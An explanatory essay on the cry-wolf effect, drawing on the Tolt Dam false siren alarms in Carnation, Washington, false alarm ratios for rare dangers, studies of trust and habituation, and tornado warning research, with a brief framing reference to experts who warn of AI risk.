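# False alarms and trust in warnings: the cry-wolf effect and what it implies for AI risk experts

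## What counts as a false alarm, and why rare dangers produce many

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not happen, whether or not the warner had good grounds for giving it. The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people trust later warnings less or respond to them less. Forecasters and emergency managers worry that each false alarm makes the public slower to act on the next warning. The same worry now applies to experts who warn of severe risks from artificial intelligence, since people who think the early warnings were false alarms may dismiss later ones.

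Carnation, Washington, a farming town of about 2,000 people, lies downstream of the City of Seattle's Tolt Dam. For decades the dam's warning sirens sounded a test every Wednesday at noon. On Tuesday, 28 July 2020, they broadcast a false message that the dam had failed and that everyone should leave. The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) found that operators could not switch the sirens off, and the message ran for 38 minutes. By the end of March 2024 the town had heard eight false alarms in under four years. Mayor Jim Ribail told the magazine Nautilus that each time he drove up to the evacuation site and waited for the residents, but nobody else came.

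His account fits the later alarms better than the first. Most of the town did leave in 2020, according to KUOW's *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure*, and so many people drove up the walking route that they blocked it. An empty site is also imperfect evidence that people stayed at home, because the site is for people on foot and officials advised anyone with a car to drive out of town. But residents do describe a change. Collienne Becker, who stood in her driveway in 2020 expecting to die, told Nautilus that she would now feel the same panic but then wait to see whether the alarm was real.

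The federal dam regulator concluded that the frequent tests and the false alarms together had become "detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety", and Seattle turned the sirens off. Seattle later reconnected them at the town's request, and according to the City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready*, a single yearly test, first set for November 2025, replaces the Wednesday ones. Because the regulator blamed the tests as well as the false alarms, Carnation doesn't show the effect of false alarms alone. Some of the lost response may be warning fatigue, in which people respond less because of the number or duration of warnings, even accurate ones.

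### The boy lied

Ribail drew a comparison to the boy who cried wolf. In the Library of Congress's version of Aesop's fable, *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a bored shepherd boy who has seen nothing resembling a wolf runs to the village shouting that one has come. The villagers drop their work, run to the pasture and find him laughing. He does it again a few days later. When a wolf does attack, the villagers hear him but stay where they are, and the wolf kills many of the sheep. The moral is that nobody believes liars, even when they tell the truth.

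People who cite the fable tend to leave out that the boy lied. The villagers had learned not to trust him, which was reasonable, though it ended badly. Nobody lied in Carnation, where the Seattle reviewers traced the unplanned soundings to computer problems, water in the equipment, a short circuit during maintenance, an unreadable display panel, human error and confusion with another siren nearby. The eighth happened because a contractor's employee forgot to cut the link to the sirens before working on them remotely.

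In a more recent case, on 29 November 2026, the National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning for part of Alaska after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off the Aleutian Islands. Staff at Washington State's emergency management agency set off sirens along their own coast before they had understood which area the warning covered. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) reports that residents jammed the roads to high ground, and that a city council member in Ilwaco feared they would not trust the sirens next time. The agency admitted the mistake the next day.

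A false alarm caused by a broken siren or a careless operator gives people some reason for doubt, though repairs and training can address it. Other false alarms involve no mistake. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* retells the fable with an honest boy who hears wolf-like noises and announces a 5% chance of a wolf. No wolf comes, the villagers grow smug, and on the third day they stay in bed and the wolf eats them. If the boy's 5% was exactly right, the chance of two wolfless days in a row was about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). It would take 59 false alarms in a row for the chance of such a run to fall below 5%. The boy may still be a poor judge of wolves, but the villagers can learn almost nothing about his judgment from two false alarms, whereas Aesop's villagers learned a great deal about their boy from two lies.

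PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for warning agencies, compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which is a sensible purchase even if the house never burns down. The comparison applies only to warnings based on a fair reading of the evidence, which excludes those from the shepherd boy and the technicians in Carnation.

### Scoring warnings

Forecasters score warnings with a two-by-two table that sets what the warner announced against what happened.

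| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning given | Missed event | All clear |

CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, illustrates the table with an invented year of daily rain forecasts: 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 missed events and 222 days when forecasters correctly predicted no rain. The probability of detection is the share of events that had a warning, here 82 out of 105, or 78%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were false, here 38 out of 120, or 32%. Each is easy to improve at the other's expense. Forecasting rain every day would catch every rainy day but add many false alarms, while forecasting it only when it is nearly certain would give fewer false alarms but miss more rainy days.

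A third measure, the false alarm *rate*, is easily confused with the second, the false alarm *ratio*. The rate is the share of safe occasions on which the alarm sounded, in this example 38 of the 260 dry days, or 15%. The ratio divides the same 38 false alarms by the total number of warnings. Even specialists confuse the two. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), Barnes and colleagues corrected their own earlier paper, which had called the ratio a rate and swapped the headings of the table. They also surveyed articles published in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

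The two figures for rain are 32% and 15%, so confusing them would mislead a reader only slightly, but the gap is much larger for rare dangers.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose that danger is present on 1% of days, and that a detector catches 90% of dangers but also fires on 5% of safe days. Over 10,000 days there are 100 dangerous days and 9,900 safe ones. The detector gives 90 true alarms (90% of 100) and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so its false alarm ratio is about 85% (495 of 585). The ratio is this high even though nobody has been careless, because safe days are so common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the dangerous ones.

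In general, if *p* is the share of days with danger, *d* the probability of detection and *f* the false alarm rate, then

false alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*)

With the same detector and only the frequency of danger changing, the result runs from excellent to dreadful:

| Days with danger | True alarms per 10,000 days | False alarms per 10,000 days | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
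| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 98% |

Catching more dangers barely lowers the false alarm ratio. In the 1% case, the ratio would still be 83% even if the detector caught every danger. Reducing alarms on safe days helps much more. To bring false alarms down to half of all alarms, the detector could fire on no more than about 0.9% of safe days.

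*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) uses almost the same numbers for an imaginary scanner that looks for explosives in air cargo. Its developers test it on items whose contents they know and are pleased that it catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless items. The operators see only the alarms, of which 15% are real, and may start ignoring the scanner or turn it off. Both sets of figures are accurate. People who hear a public warning siren are like the operators, because they also see only the alarms.

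Her remedy is a second, more exacting scanner that examines only the items the first one flagged. Threats are much less rare among those items, at 15% instead of 1%. In her example, 78% of the final alarms are real, but the two scanners together miss 12 threats in 100, compared with 10 for the first scanner alone.

A high false alarm ratio also does not make an alarm worthless. In the 1% case, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1 in 100 to about 15 in 100, while on a day without an alarm the chance is roughly 1 in 940. Someone who ignores the alarm because it is usually wrong is ignoring a roughly fifteenfold increase in the chance of danger. Overall accuracy is not a good guide to an alarm's value either. This detector is right on 95% of days, but a detector that never sounded would be right on 99% and miss every danger.

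Real warning systems fall in the lower rows of the table. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the Tolt Dam is a far more extreme case. The Seattle reviewers cite an estimate that the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given year. A siren that went off by mistake once a century would therefore give about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Carnation's siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. That is bad engineering, but even with good engineering, nearly all of the siren's alarms would have been false.

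### Close calls and partly right warnings

This arithmetic assumes that someone can say whether the event happened. In June 2026 the authorities in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered hundreds of people out of coastal properties ahead of a forecast swell. The swell arrived, and one buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres, but damage and flooding were limited. Commentators asked whether the warning had been an overreaction, as Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) recount in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*. The warning was a hit if the event is defined as extreme waves, but for most of those who left it was a false alarm if the event is defined as flooded houses. Tides and the shape of the seabed and coast affect which streets flood, and models capture them imperfectly, so a household that stayed dry may have had a near miss, meaning that the swell could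 have harmed it but by chance did not.

The two-by-two table has no box for near misses. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), which Barnes and colleagues later corrected, proposed a conceptual model in which warning accuracy is a matter of degree and close calls lie between a full hit and an outright false alarm. Other forecasts are also hard to score. CAWCR gives the example of a forecast that puts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. It scores poorly on most standard measures, though a forecaster preparing a public warning might find it very useful.

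*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, about what would make a flood warning a hit. Most accepted either a river at a hazardous level or an actual overflow or breach of the levee, so many would have counted a close call as a hit. Whichever definition people used, the study found no significant relationship between each municipality's actual false alarm ratio and the perceived ratio, meaning how often residents believed that warnings turned out false. Only the perceived ratio was associated with a lower probability of evacuating. The belief that warnings are often false may keep people at home, but people who stay at home may equally prefer to remember the warnings as wrong, and it is hard to tell which from a survey of this kind.

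### Belief, trust, intention and behaviour

The word "response" is also ambiguous. Researchers who look for a cry-wolf effect may measure whether people believe a particular warning, whether they trust its source, what they say they would do, or what they do when the siren sounds. Studies often merge these measures, but they can differ within one person. Becker expected to feel panic at the next siren, so she half believed it, but she no longer trusted the system and said she would wait and check. Nobody knows what she would actually do if water were on the way.

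Trust in the source can also fall for reasons that have little to do with false alarms. When a cyclone approached New Zealand's North Island in April 2026, one mayor in Hawke's Bay refused to join neighbouring councils in declaring an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues call the result of such disputes "institutional trust fatigue". Researchers who measured only confidence in the authorities could easily mistake this fatigue for a cry-wolf effect.

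Compliance, which means doing what the warning advises, is the outcome that saves lives. It is also the hardest of the four outcomes to observe, because real emergencies are rare and researchers are seldom present when one begins. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the other three. The Seattle reviewers, for example, found in interviews that people had lost confidence, and wrote that this *may* hinder a timely response in a real emergency. Their inference from trust to behaviour is sensible, but they had no dam failure to test it against.

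How people respond to an alarm also depends on what others are doing. Kira Avery, who runs Carnation's senior centre, told Nautilus that she and her colleagues realised the first alarm was not a test when they saw city workers getting into their cars. She also said people at the centre now know the evacuation procedures better than before the false alarms began.

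## How a false alarm could weaken the response to the next warning

People might respond less to a warning after a false alarm for at least four reasons. They may conclude that the source is often wrong. They may have heard the signal so many times that they hardly notice it, which psychologists call habituation. They may remember that they obeyed the last warning and lost a night's sleep for nothing. Or they may decide that whoever issued it was lying or incompetent. One person can have all four reactions at once, but each would affect their response to the next warning differently and need a different remedy.

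| Route | Who would respond less next time | What would bring the response back |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the source is unreliable | People who had expected its warnings to be true | True warnings |
| Habituation | Anyone who has heard the signal often, even if it was accurate | A rest from the signal, or a new sound |
| Learning that acting was costly and useless | People who acted last time, especially those whose trouble was greatest | Cheaper or more useful actions |
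| Inferring bad faith or incompetence | People who blame the warner, who may also doubt the same warner on other subjects | A believable explanation, or a new warner |

Where habituation is the cause, the result is strictly warning fatigue and not a cry-wolf effect, though the two look alike from outside.

### Learning that the source is unreliable

Suppose a newcomer to a town expects 80% of its siren warnings to be true, and is about as confident in this estimate as if she had heard ten warnings, eight of them true. After five false alarms, it is as if she had heard eight true warnings out of 15, so her estimate falls to 53%. Her neighbour expects only 25% of warnings to be true, which is roughly the figure for American tornado warnings, and his long experience makes him as confident as if he had heard a hundred warnings. The same five false alarms bring his count to 25 true warnings out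 of 105, so his estimate falls only to 24%.

In general, if a listener expects a share *s* of warnings to be true, on evidence worth *n* warnings, then after *k* false alarms in a row

new estimate = *sn* / (*n* + *k*)

Most of the difference between the neighbours comes from experience. Someone who expected 80% of warnings to be true, based on evidence equivalent to a hundred warnings, would fall only to 76%, while someone who expected 25% based on evidence equivalent to ten would fall to 17%. False alarms therefore damage trust most among people who think highly of a source but know little about it. Trust also recovers slowly, because the newcomer would need to hear 20 true warnings in a row to get back to 80%, which could take longer than her lifetime if the danger is rare.

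A driving simulator experiment by Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, comes close to testing this. Each of 80 people received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind, one of which was false. Drivers who got the false alert first then delayed a real emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, against 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, everyone had received one true and one false alert, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The updating rule predicts both results, because a single alert greatly changes a newcomer's estimate, and the order doesn't matter once both groups have received the same number of true and false alerts.

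Earlier laboratory experiments had similar results, though they measured fear rather than action. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) reported experiments in which he told volunteers that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. He measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductance. After a cancelled threat, volunteers were less afraid of the next one. The drop was larger when the cancelled shock had seemed more probable, as the newcomer's case would suggest, and when the new threat resembled the old one. Breznitz thought the effect too complicated to study outside the laboratory. His volunteers had not felt the shock beforehand, and people can act on a warning without being frightened by it, so his results are only a rough guide to how a town responds to its siren.

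### From belief to response

People may still act on a warning after lowering their estimate of the chance that it is true. If drivers only have to change lanes, a 24% chance that an ambulance is coming is reason enough to do it. A perfectly calculating listener would respond to every warning until her estimate fell below a break-even point, and ignore every warning after that.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students do a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly in proportion to their reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

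Matching is an odd strategy if answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one. When 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers them all is right 75% of the time, while one who answers three-quarters of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time. But if people do behave this way outside the laboratory, even a small drop in a warning agency's reliability will reduce the response to its warnings. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, found that more urgent alarms raised response rates only modestly, and that the difficulty of the main task also had a modest effect.

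Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that people who work with alarms for a living also often respond slowly or not at all, because most warnings of rare dangers are false. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that designers in aviation, health care and process industries tend to set alarm thresholds very low because they fear a missed event more than a false alarm. This adds to the number of false alarms.

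Wiczorek and Meyer also tested whether operators' distrust can be corrected. Eighty students sorted pictures of products into sound and faulty ones with advice from a computer that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the pictures so that a person working alone would do worse than the 90% computer but better than the 70% one. Students followed the 90% computer less than they should have. When the researchers told them after every decision whether they had been right, they trusted it more, used it more and scored higher. This fits the learning route, but other students kept following the 70% computer when they had reason to ignore it, even after being told about their mistakes. It seems that people can learn to trust a good source without learning to distrust a bad one. People living near a dam also have less chance to learn than these students did, because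 they don't get 200 practice alarms with feedback after each.

A recent result is harder to reconcile with these findings. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to spot hazards as fast as they could. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and a warning beep made drivers faster even when it came half a second early or a tenth of a second late. In the second, half the videos were safe, and some beeps were false alarms (20% for one group and 50% for the other). The beeps didn't make either group faster or more accurate at spotting hazards.

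If people matched their response to reliability, beeps that were right 80% of the time should have helped the drivers a good deal. One possible reason they didn't is that the drivers found about 93% of the hazards anyway and had little use for a beep. Another is that the drivers heard so many false alarms that they got used to the beeps. Song and Wolfe gave them at least 20 false alarms in a session, whereas the studies in which drivers tolerated false alarms gave them eight or fewer.

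### Getting used to the signal

Alexander the Great is said to have marched his cavalry noisily up and down so often that his enemy Porus, at first anxious, stopped reacting. Porus may have reasoned that the noise meant nothing, or he may have stopped noticing it. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in people because false alarms are nearly always repeated signals too. To separate them, an experimenter has to repeat the same signal equally often with and without the danger.

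Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, studied wild magpies in Western Australia. They recorded the alarm calls of two members of each of eight groups and played them to a third member, repeating each call eight times at 30-second intervals. When they played one caller's alarm, they uncovered a rubber snake near the listening bird and tugged it with fishing line at every call, but they kept the snake hidden when they played the other caller's alarm. They then measured how much of the next half-minute the bird spent upright and scanning for predators.

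| | After the first call | After the eighth call |
|---|---|---|
| Snake visible | 72% | 56% |
| No snake | 59% | 9% |

The birds heard the same number of calls in both conditions, so repetition alone can't explain the sharp drop in the second row. When there was a snake, the birds may have been watching it rather than heeding the call, so Silvestri and colleagues waited ten minutes and then played one call from each caller with no snake present. The birds were significantly more vigilant after the call that had earlier come with a snake, which shows they had remembered which alarm was false.

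The experiment tested only eight magpies. It used one recording for each caller, so the birds may have remembered the recording and not the individual. It also doesn't completely rule out habituation, because animals get used to a signal more slowly when it comes with something important to them, such as a snake. But it does show that whether alarms are true matters, as well as how many there are. Silvestri and colleagues cite similar findings in ground squirrels and vervet monkeys, which respond less to callers that have proved unreliable.

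In *Warning fatigue*, Mackie (2014) built a questionnaire covering trust, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness, and used it to follow residents of bushfire-prone parts of Australia through the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012. Fatigue was highest at the start and then fell, as Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports. It should have risen from month to month if the season's official warnings were wearing people down. Mackie suspected that the early fatigue came from media coverage of the coming fires, which runs all winter. People could still have become habituated, but to news stories rather than to warnings. A long run of air-raid alerts would be a harsher test than one fire season.

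### Learning that acting was costly and useless

A family hears a flood warning, packs the car, sits in traffic for three hours, sleeps badly in a school gymnasium and comes home to a dry house. They may still think the forecasters are competent and the next warning is as likely to be true as the last. But they now know what an evacuation is like, so next time they may wait an hour or two to see what happens.

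On this route, the effect should depend on what people did in response to the false alarm and how much trouble it was. A false alarm that sends people into a hallway for ten minutes should do little harm, while one that empties a city should do much more. People who respond can face ridicule as well as lose money and time. Mackie describes New Zealanders who took the early warnings of bird flu seriously and whose friends and relatives then made fun of them.

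When people act also matters. In some of his experiments, Breznitz gave volunteers three warnings over three minutes and let them take protective action at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. If people behave like this in real emergencies, the most obedient will have gone to all the trouble of protecting themselves by the time officials cancel the warning, while those who waited will have avoided it.

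Surveys have difficulty detecting whether a wasted evacuation makes people less willing to leave again. People who evacuated last time are probably cautious by nature, so they may evacuate more often next time than neighbours who stayed, even if the wasted trip has made them more reluctant. To detect the effect, researchers would have to follow the same people from one warning to the next, or compare people whose trips cost them different amounts.

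False alarms should also weaken responses less when ignoring a true alarm would be much worse than responding to a false one. A bird that looks up at a false alarm loses a few seconds of feeding, but one that ignores a true alarm may die, so biologists expect animals to tolerate many false alarms where predators are dangerous. The magpies fit this expectation, since they still responded somewhat even to the false caller. People who face a flood or a dam failure have as much reason to tolerate false alarms, provided that the advice takes little effort to follow.

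### Doubting the warner's honesty or competence

People can judge someone's character from a single episode and apply that judgment to everything the person says. After the boy lied about wolves, Aesop's villagers would have been wise to doubt what he told them about other subjects too. By contrast, when people decide that a siren is unreliable, their judgment applies only to that siren.

The effect of a false alarm should also depend on its cause, and so on whether anyone explains it. The evidence on explanations conflicts. Breznitz gave some volunteers new information about why he had cancelled the threat, but this did not restore the credibility of his next one. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, a review concerned with nuclear power plants, argue that officials can limit the harm of a false alarm by explaining clearly what went wrong. Perhaps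 an explanation changes what people decide to do without affecting their bodily fear, which is what Breznitz measured. The content of the explanation must matter too. People can excuse a forecaster if the storm turned north overnight, but admitting that an employee forgot to cut the link to the sirens, though just as honest, confirms what the critics of Carnation's sirens already thought.

People can also have grounds to doubt a warner who is honest and competent but has different priorities from theirs. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, analyse this case with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Their model has two players, an authority and an evacuee. The authority has a detector that reads "threat" or "no threat" and is right a known share of the time. It sees the reading and decides whether to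 order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only the order, and decides whether to leave. He does better to leave if

chance of a real threat, given the order > cost of leaving / (harm from a threat × chance that leaving prevents the harm)

When an evacuation is less of a burden for the authority than for the evacuee, the authority may want him to leave even if the detector reads "no threat", because the detector could be wrong. If he obeyed every order, the authority would order an evacuation whatever the reading, and he would learn nothing from an order. The authority would have no reason to give orders if he never obeyed them. The two reach an equilibrium between these extremes, in which the authority orders an evacuation on every "threat" reading and on some "no threat" readings, and the evacuee, knowing this, leaves only some of the time. Rigos and colleagues call this outcome the cry-wolf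 effect.

Their numerical example contains an error. They assume a 1 in 2,000 chance of a threat, harm of $1.5 million and a $200 cost to the evacuee of leaving, and they place the cry-wolf outcome at a detector accuracy of 80%. With those figures, the evacuee should leave whenever the chance of a threat is above about 1 in 7,400, so he should obey even an uninformative order. The effect appears if leaving costs him $1,500 and the authority's costs stay at $100 for each person evacuated and $20 for giving the order. At 80% accuracy, the authority then orders an evacuation on about 28% of "no threat" readings, and the evacuee obeys only about 23% of orders. At 90% accuracy, a "no threat" reading makes a threat unlikely enough that the authority gives no order, and the evacuee obeys every order.

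Rigos and colleagues therefore recommend better detection as the main remedy. Making orders more expensive to give would also work, because the authority would then give them only after a "threat" reading, but the extra expense would be a waste.

Rigos and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that authorities should announce drills. An unannounced drill is an evacuation order that the authority gives knowing there is no threat. Such drills make any given order less likely to be real, so people who know about them have less reason to leave. If the authority announces its drills, people can tell that an order without an announcement is not a drill. Rigos and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced drills have other uses, such as showing researchers how people really behave.

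The model contains no drills, and its evacuee doesn't remember past alarms. He doubts the order because of what he knows about the authority's incentives, so he would doubt even the first one he heard. The model therefore explains how partial obedience can be reasonable, but not how a particular false alarm changes anyone's mind. It also gives no reason to think Carnation's weekly tests did harm, since everybody in town knew that a siren at noon on a Wednesday was a test. If the federal dam regulator was right to blame the tests, habituation is the more likely cause.

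## Tornado warnings: casualties, behaviour and perception

Researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect more closely in tornado warnings than anywhere else, and their results conflict. The National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, warns people in an area when radar data or a spotter's report suggests that a tornado has formed or soon will. They may have only minutes to reach shelter. The Service counts the warning as a false alarm unless someone confirms a tornado inside the warned area while the warning is in force. The warning is therefore a false alarm even if a tornado touches down a mile outside the area or five minutes after the warning expires.

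By this standard, 69% of tornado warnings are false alarms, according to figures cited in *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025). The share was 74% between 2009 and early 2014.

Forecasters reserve tornado emergencies, which are rarer and more serious than ordinary warnings, for storms likely to do catastrophic damage. Wolff and colleagues found that only three of the 89 emergencies (3%) from 2014 to 2023 were false alarms. All three were for one Arkansas thunderstorm, in which strong winds and poor visibility probably led people to report tornado damage by mistake. The ratio is low because forecasters are supposed to have confirmation of a tornado before they declare an emergency. But if an emergency counts as a hit only when the tornado rates at least EF-4, the second-highest of six damage ratings, the false alarm ratio is 69%,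 the same as for ordinary warnings. Emergencies covered only 18% of deadly tornadoes.

Until October 2007 the Service warned whole counties, so people often heard warnings for storms that would not come near them. Since then forecasters have outlined the threatened area instead. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, calculated that the change cut the average warned area to about 40% of its former size. The main study of casualties covers the years before the change, and the main surveys of behaviour cover the years after.

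### Deaths and injuries

If false alarms make people slower to shelter, tornadoes should kill more people where a larger share of warnings have been false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different false alarm ratios, using a regression to hold other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they drew the areas differently and when they averaged the ratio over different periods. The national ratio fell between 1986 and 2004, and they estimate that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

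Casualty records don't rely on people to recall what they did or guess what they would do. But they also contain nothing about behaviour, so Simmons and Sutter had to infer that the extra deaths came from people ignoring warnings. To see how large a change in behaviour this would require, suppose that 60% of people in a tornado's path normally take shelter, and that sheltering cuts their chance of being killed by 70%. The share who shelter would have to fall to 50% for deaths to rise by 12%, and to 36% for deaths to rise by 29%. The smaller drop seems believable, but the larger one would mean that about four in ten of the people who usually shelter had stopped.

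Places with many false alarms may instead be dangerous for other reasons. Cho and Kurdzo note that the false alarm ratio varies with the time of day, population density and how often tornadoes occur. These can all affect the death toll too. At night, for instance, people are asleep and slower to react. Tornadoes are also harder to confirm in the dark, so the Service may record a correct warning as a false alarm. A region with many night-time tornadoes could therefore have both a high false alarm ratio and a high death toll, even if its residents obeyed every warning they heard.

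Simmons and Sutter allowed for some of these differences, including the intensity and frequency of tornadoes and how much notice people had, but it is hard to allow for all of them. Counties also differ in how well their houses are built, how many people have a basement, and whether trees and hills hide an approaching tornado. Redrawing the areas wouldn't solve this problem, because houses in some regions are flimsy wherever the boundaries are drawn. Deaths are also so rare that, as Cho and Kurdzo point out, statistically significant results for them are difficult to get, so a few very deadly tornadoes can greatly affect the findings.

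Many forecasters nevertheless find the result convincing, particularly since 2011, when tornadoes killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, and more than 250 in Alabama. In *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2017), the Alabama television meteorologist James Spann said he had "no doubt" that a high false alarm ratio had killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham had been false. The National Weather Service concluded much the same about Joplin. But 80% was only slightly above the national figure at the time, so most American towns had a similar history of false alarms, including towns where people sheltered and survived.

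Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in exchange for longer notice, or the reverse. Their results therefore don't imply that forecasters should simply warn less often.

### What people count as a false alarm

The Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning has turned out false, or publicise each area's false-alarm ratio. People have to judge whether a warning was false from what they see and hear, and they don't all mean the same thing by a false alarm.

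In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm". They did 804 telephone interviews after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of the storm. Their sample has weaknesses. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and because they called landlines, 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with about 13% of the local population.

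| What people said a false alarm was | Share |
|---|---|
| A justified warning of something that then didn't happen | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good reason | 35.2% |
| Didn't know | 8.5% |
| A siren test or a malfunction | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

The people in the top row mentioned funnel clouds that never touched down and storms that changed course, which is close to how the Weather Service uses the term "false alarm". Those in the second row mostly blamed someone. Some thought a spotter had made an honest mistake, and one person said "they lied to us". For them, a false alarm is a reason to doubt the warner's honesty or competence, while people in the top row may think no worse of the forecasters after the same storm.

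Trainor and colleagues also asked people how often false alarms happened locally, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. In a regression, the county's official ratio did not significantly predict the answers, but trust in local weather providers did. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, the odds of giving a higher rating were about 26% lower. People who hear few false alarms may come to trust the forecasters, or people who like their forecasters may forgive or forget the false alarms.

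One finding by Trainor and colleagues may be an artefact of how their regression table reports categories. People who defined false alarms as unjustified warnings gave higher ratings in the simple correlations but seemed to give lower ones in the regression, which the researchers found hard to interpret. The table gives results for people with no children and no family emergency plan. If the software treated the definitions the same way, the figure is for people who did not give that definition, and the two analyses agree.

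The gap between official and perceived ratios was even wider in a later, larger study. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. On average, respondents put their local false alarm ratio at 39%, while the actual ratio in their counties had averaged about 87% over the previous five years. Roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false. Perceived and actual ratios were essentially uncorrelated (0.01).

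Perhaps people count more warnings as correct than the Weather Service does. A tornado damages a narrow strip of land, so a household that counted only tornadoes that hit its own street would think nearly every warning was false. People who say 39% are false must also be counting other events as hits, such as a tornado in the next town or a violent storm with hail. This would fit the survey of Japanese flood warnings, in which most residents accepted a dangerously high river as a hit even if it didn't overflow. The timing of the interviews may also have mattered in the earlier study, because Trainor and colleagues chose storms that had probably produced a tornado, and people who have just had one nearby are unlikely to complain about false alarms.

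It is also possible that many people had no real opinion and picked a number. Lim and colleagues asked separately how accurate tornado alerts were, and the average answer was about 64%, which is roughly consistent with the average estimate of 39% false alarms. But the two answers were almost uncorrelated. If people had a definite false alarm ratio in mind, those who thought false alarms were common should have rated the alerts less accurate.

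### What people did

Trainor and colleagues also asked people what they had done in the recent storm, and compared their answers with their county's official false alarm ratio. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. The researchers reported this as a coefficient, *B*, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds of acting (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) for each percentage point increase in the ratio. A ratio ten points higher therefore multiplies the odds by *e*^(10*B*).

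| Response, compared with doing nothing | Coefficient per point | Change in odds if the ratio is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Any protective action | −0.020 | 18% lower |
| Seeking information or protecting property | −0.027 | 24% lower |
| Taking shelter | −0.049 | 39% lower |

These are drops in odds, and the share of people who shelter falls by a smaller percentage. The correlations that Trainor and colleagues published imply that, among people who said what kind of action they took, 37% sheltered, 47% sought information or protected property, and 16% did nothing. If the false alarm ratio were ten points higher, the share who sheltered would fall to about 31%. If sheltering cuts the chance of death by 70%, as assumed above, this would raise deaths by about 6%. The ratio would have to be about 20 points higher to raise deaths by 12%, the bottom of Simmons and Sutter's range.

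Trainor and colleagues called this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. The small samples justify that caution. The published statistics imply that the regressions used only about 370 and 320 of the 804 interviews, presumably because the other people had skipped a question. In the comparison of different actions, only about 50 people had done nothing, so the figure for sheltering depends heavily on them.

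A more serious problem is that there were only 17 storms. Everyone interviewed about a storm lived in the same county and had the same official false-alarm ratio, so the study in effect compares 17 places, and the regression makes the result look more certain than it is. The regression also left out how severe each storm was, although severity varied widely. One storm was a violent EF4 tornado in Kansas, while two others, in Tulsa and Denver, produced no tornado. People have less reason to shelter from a storm that looks harmless. The researchers also averaged each county's ratio over three years that included the year of the storm, so a false alarm in Denver both raised Denver's ratio and gave its residents less reason to shelter that day. This could produce a link between high ratios and inaction even if nobody remembered any earlier false alarm.

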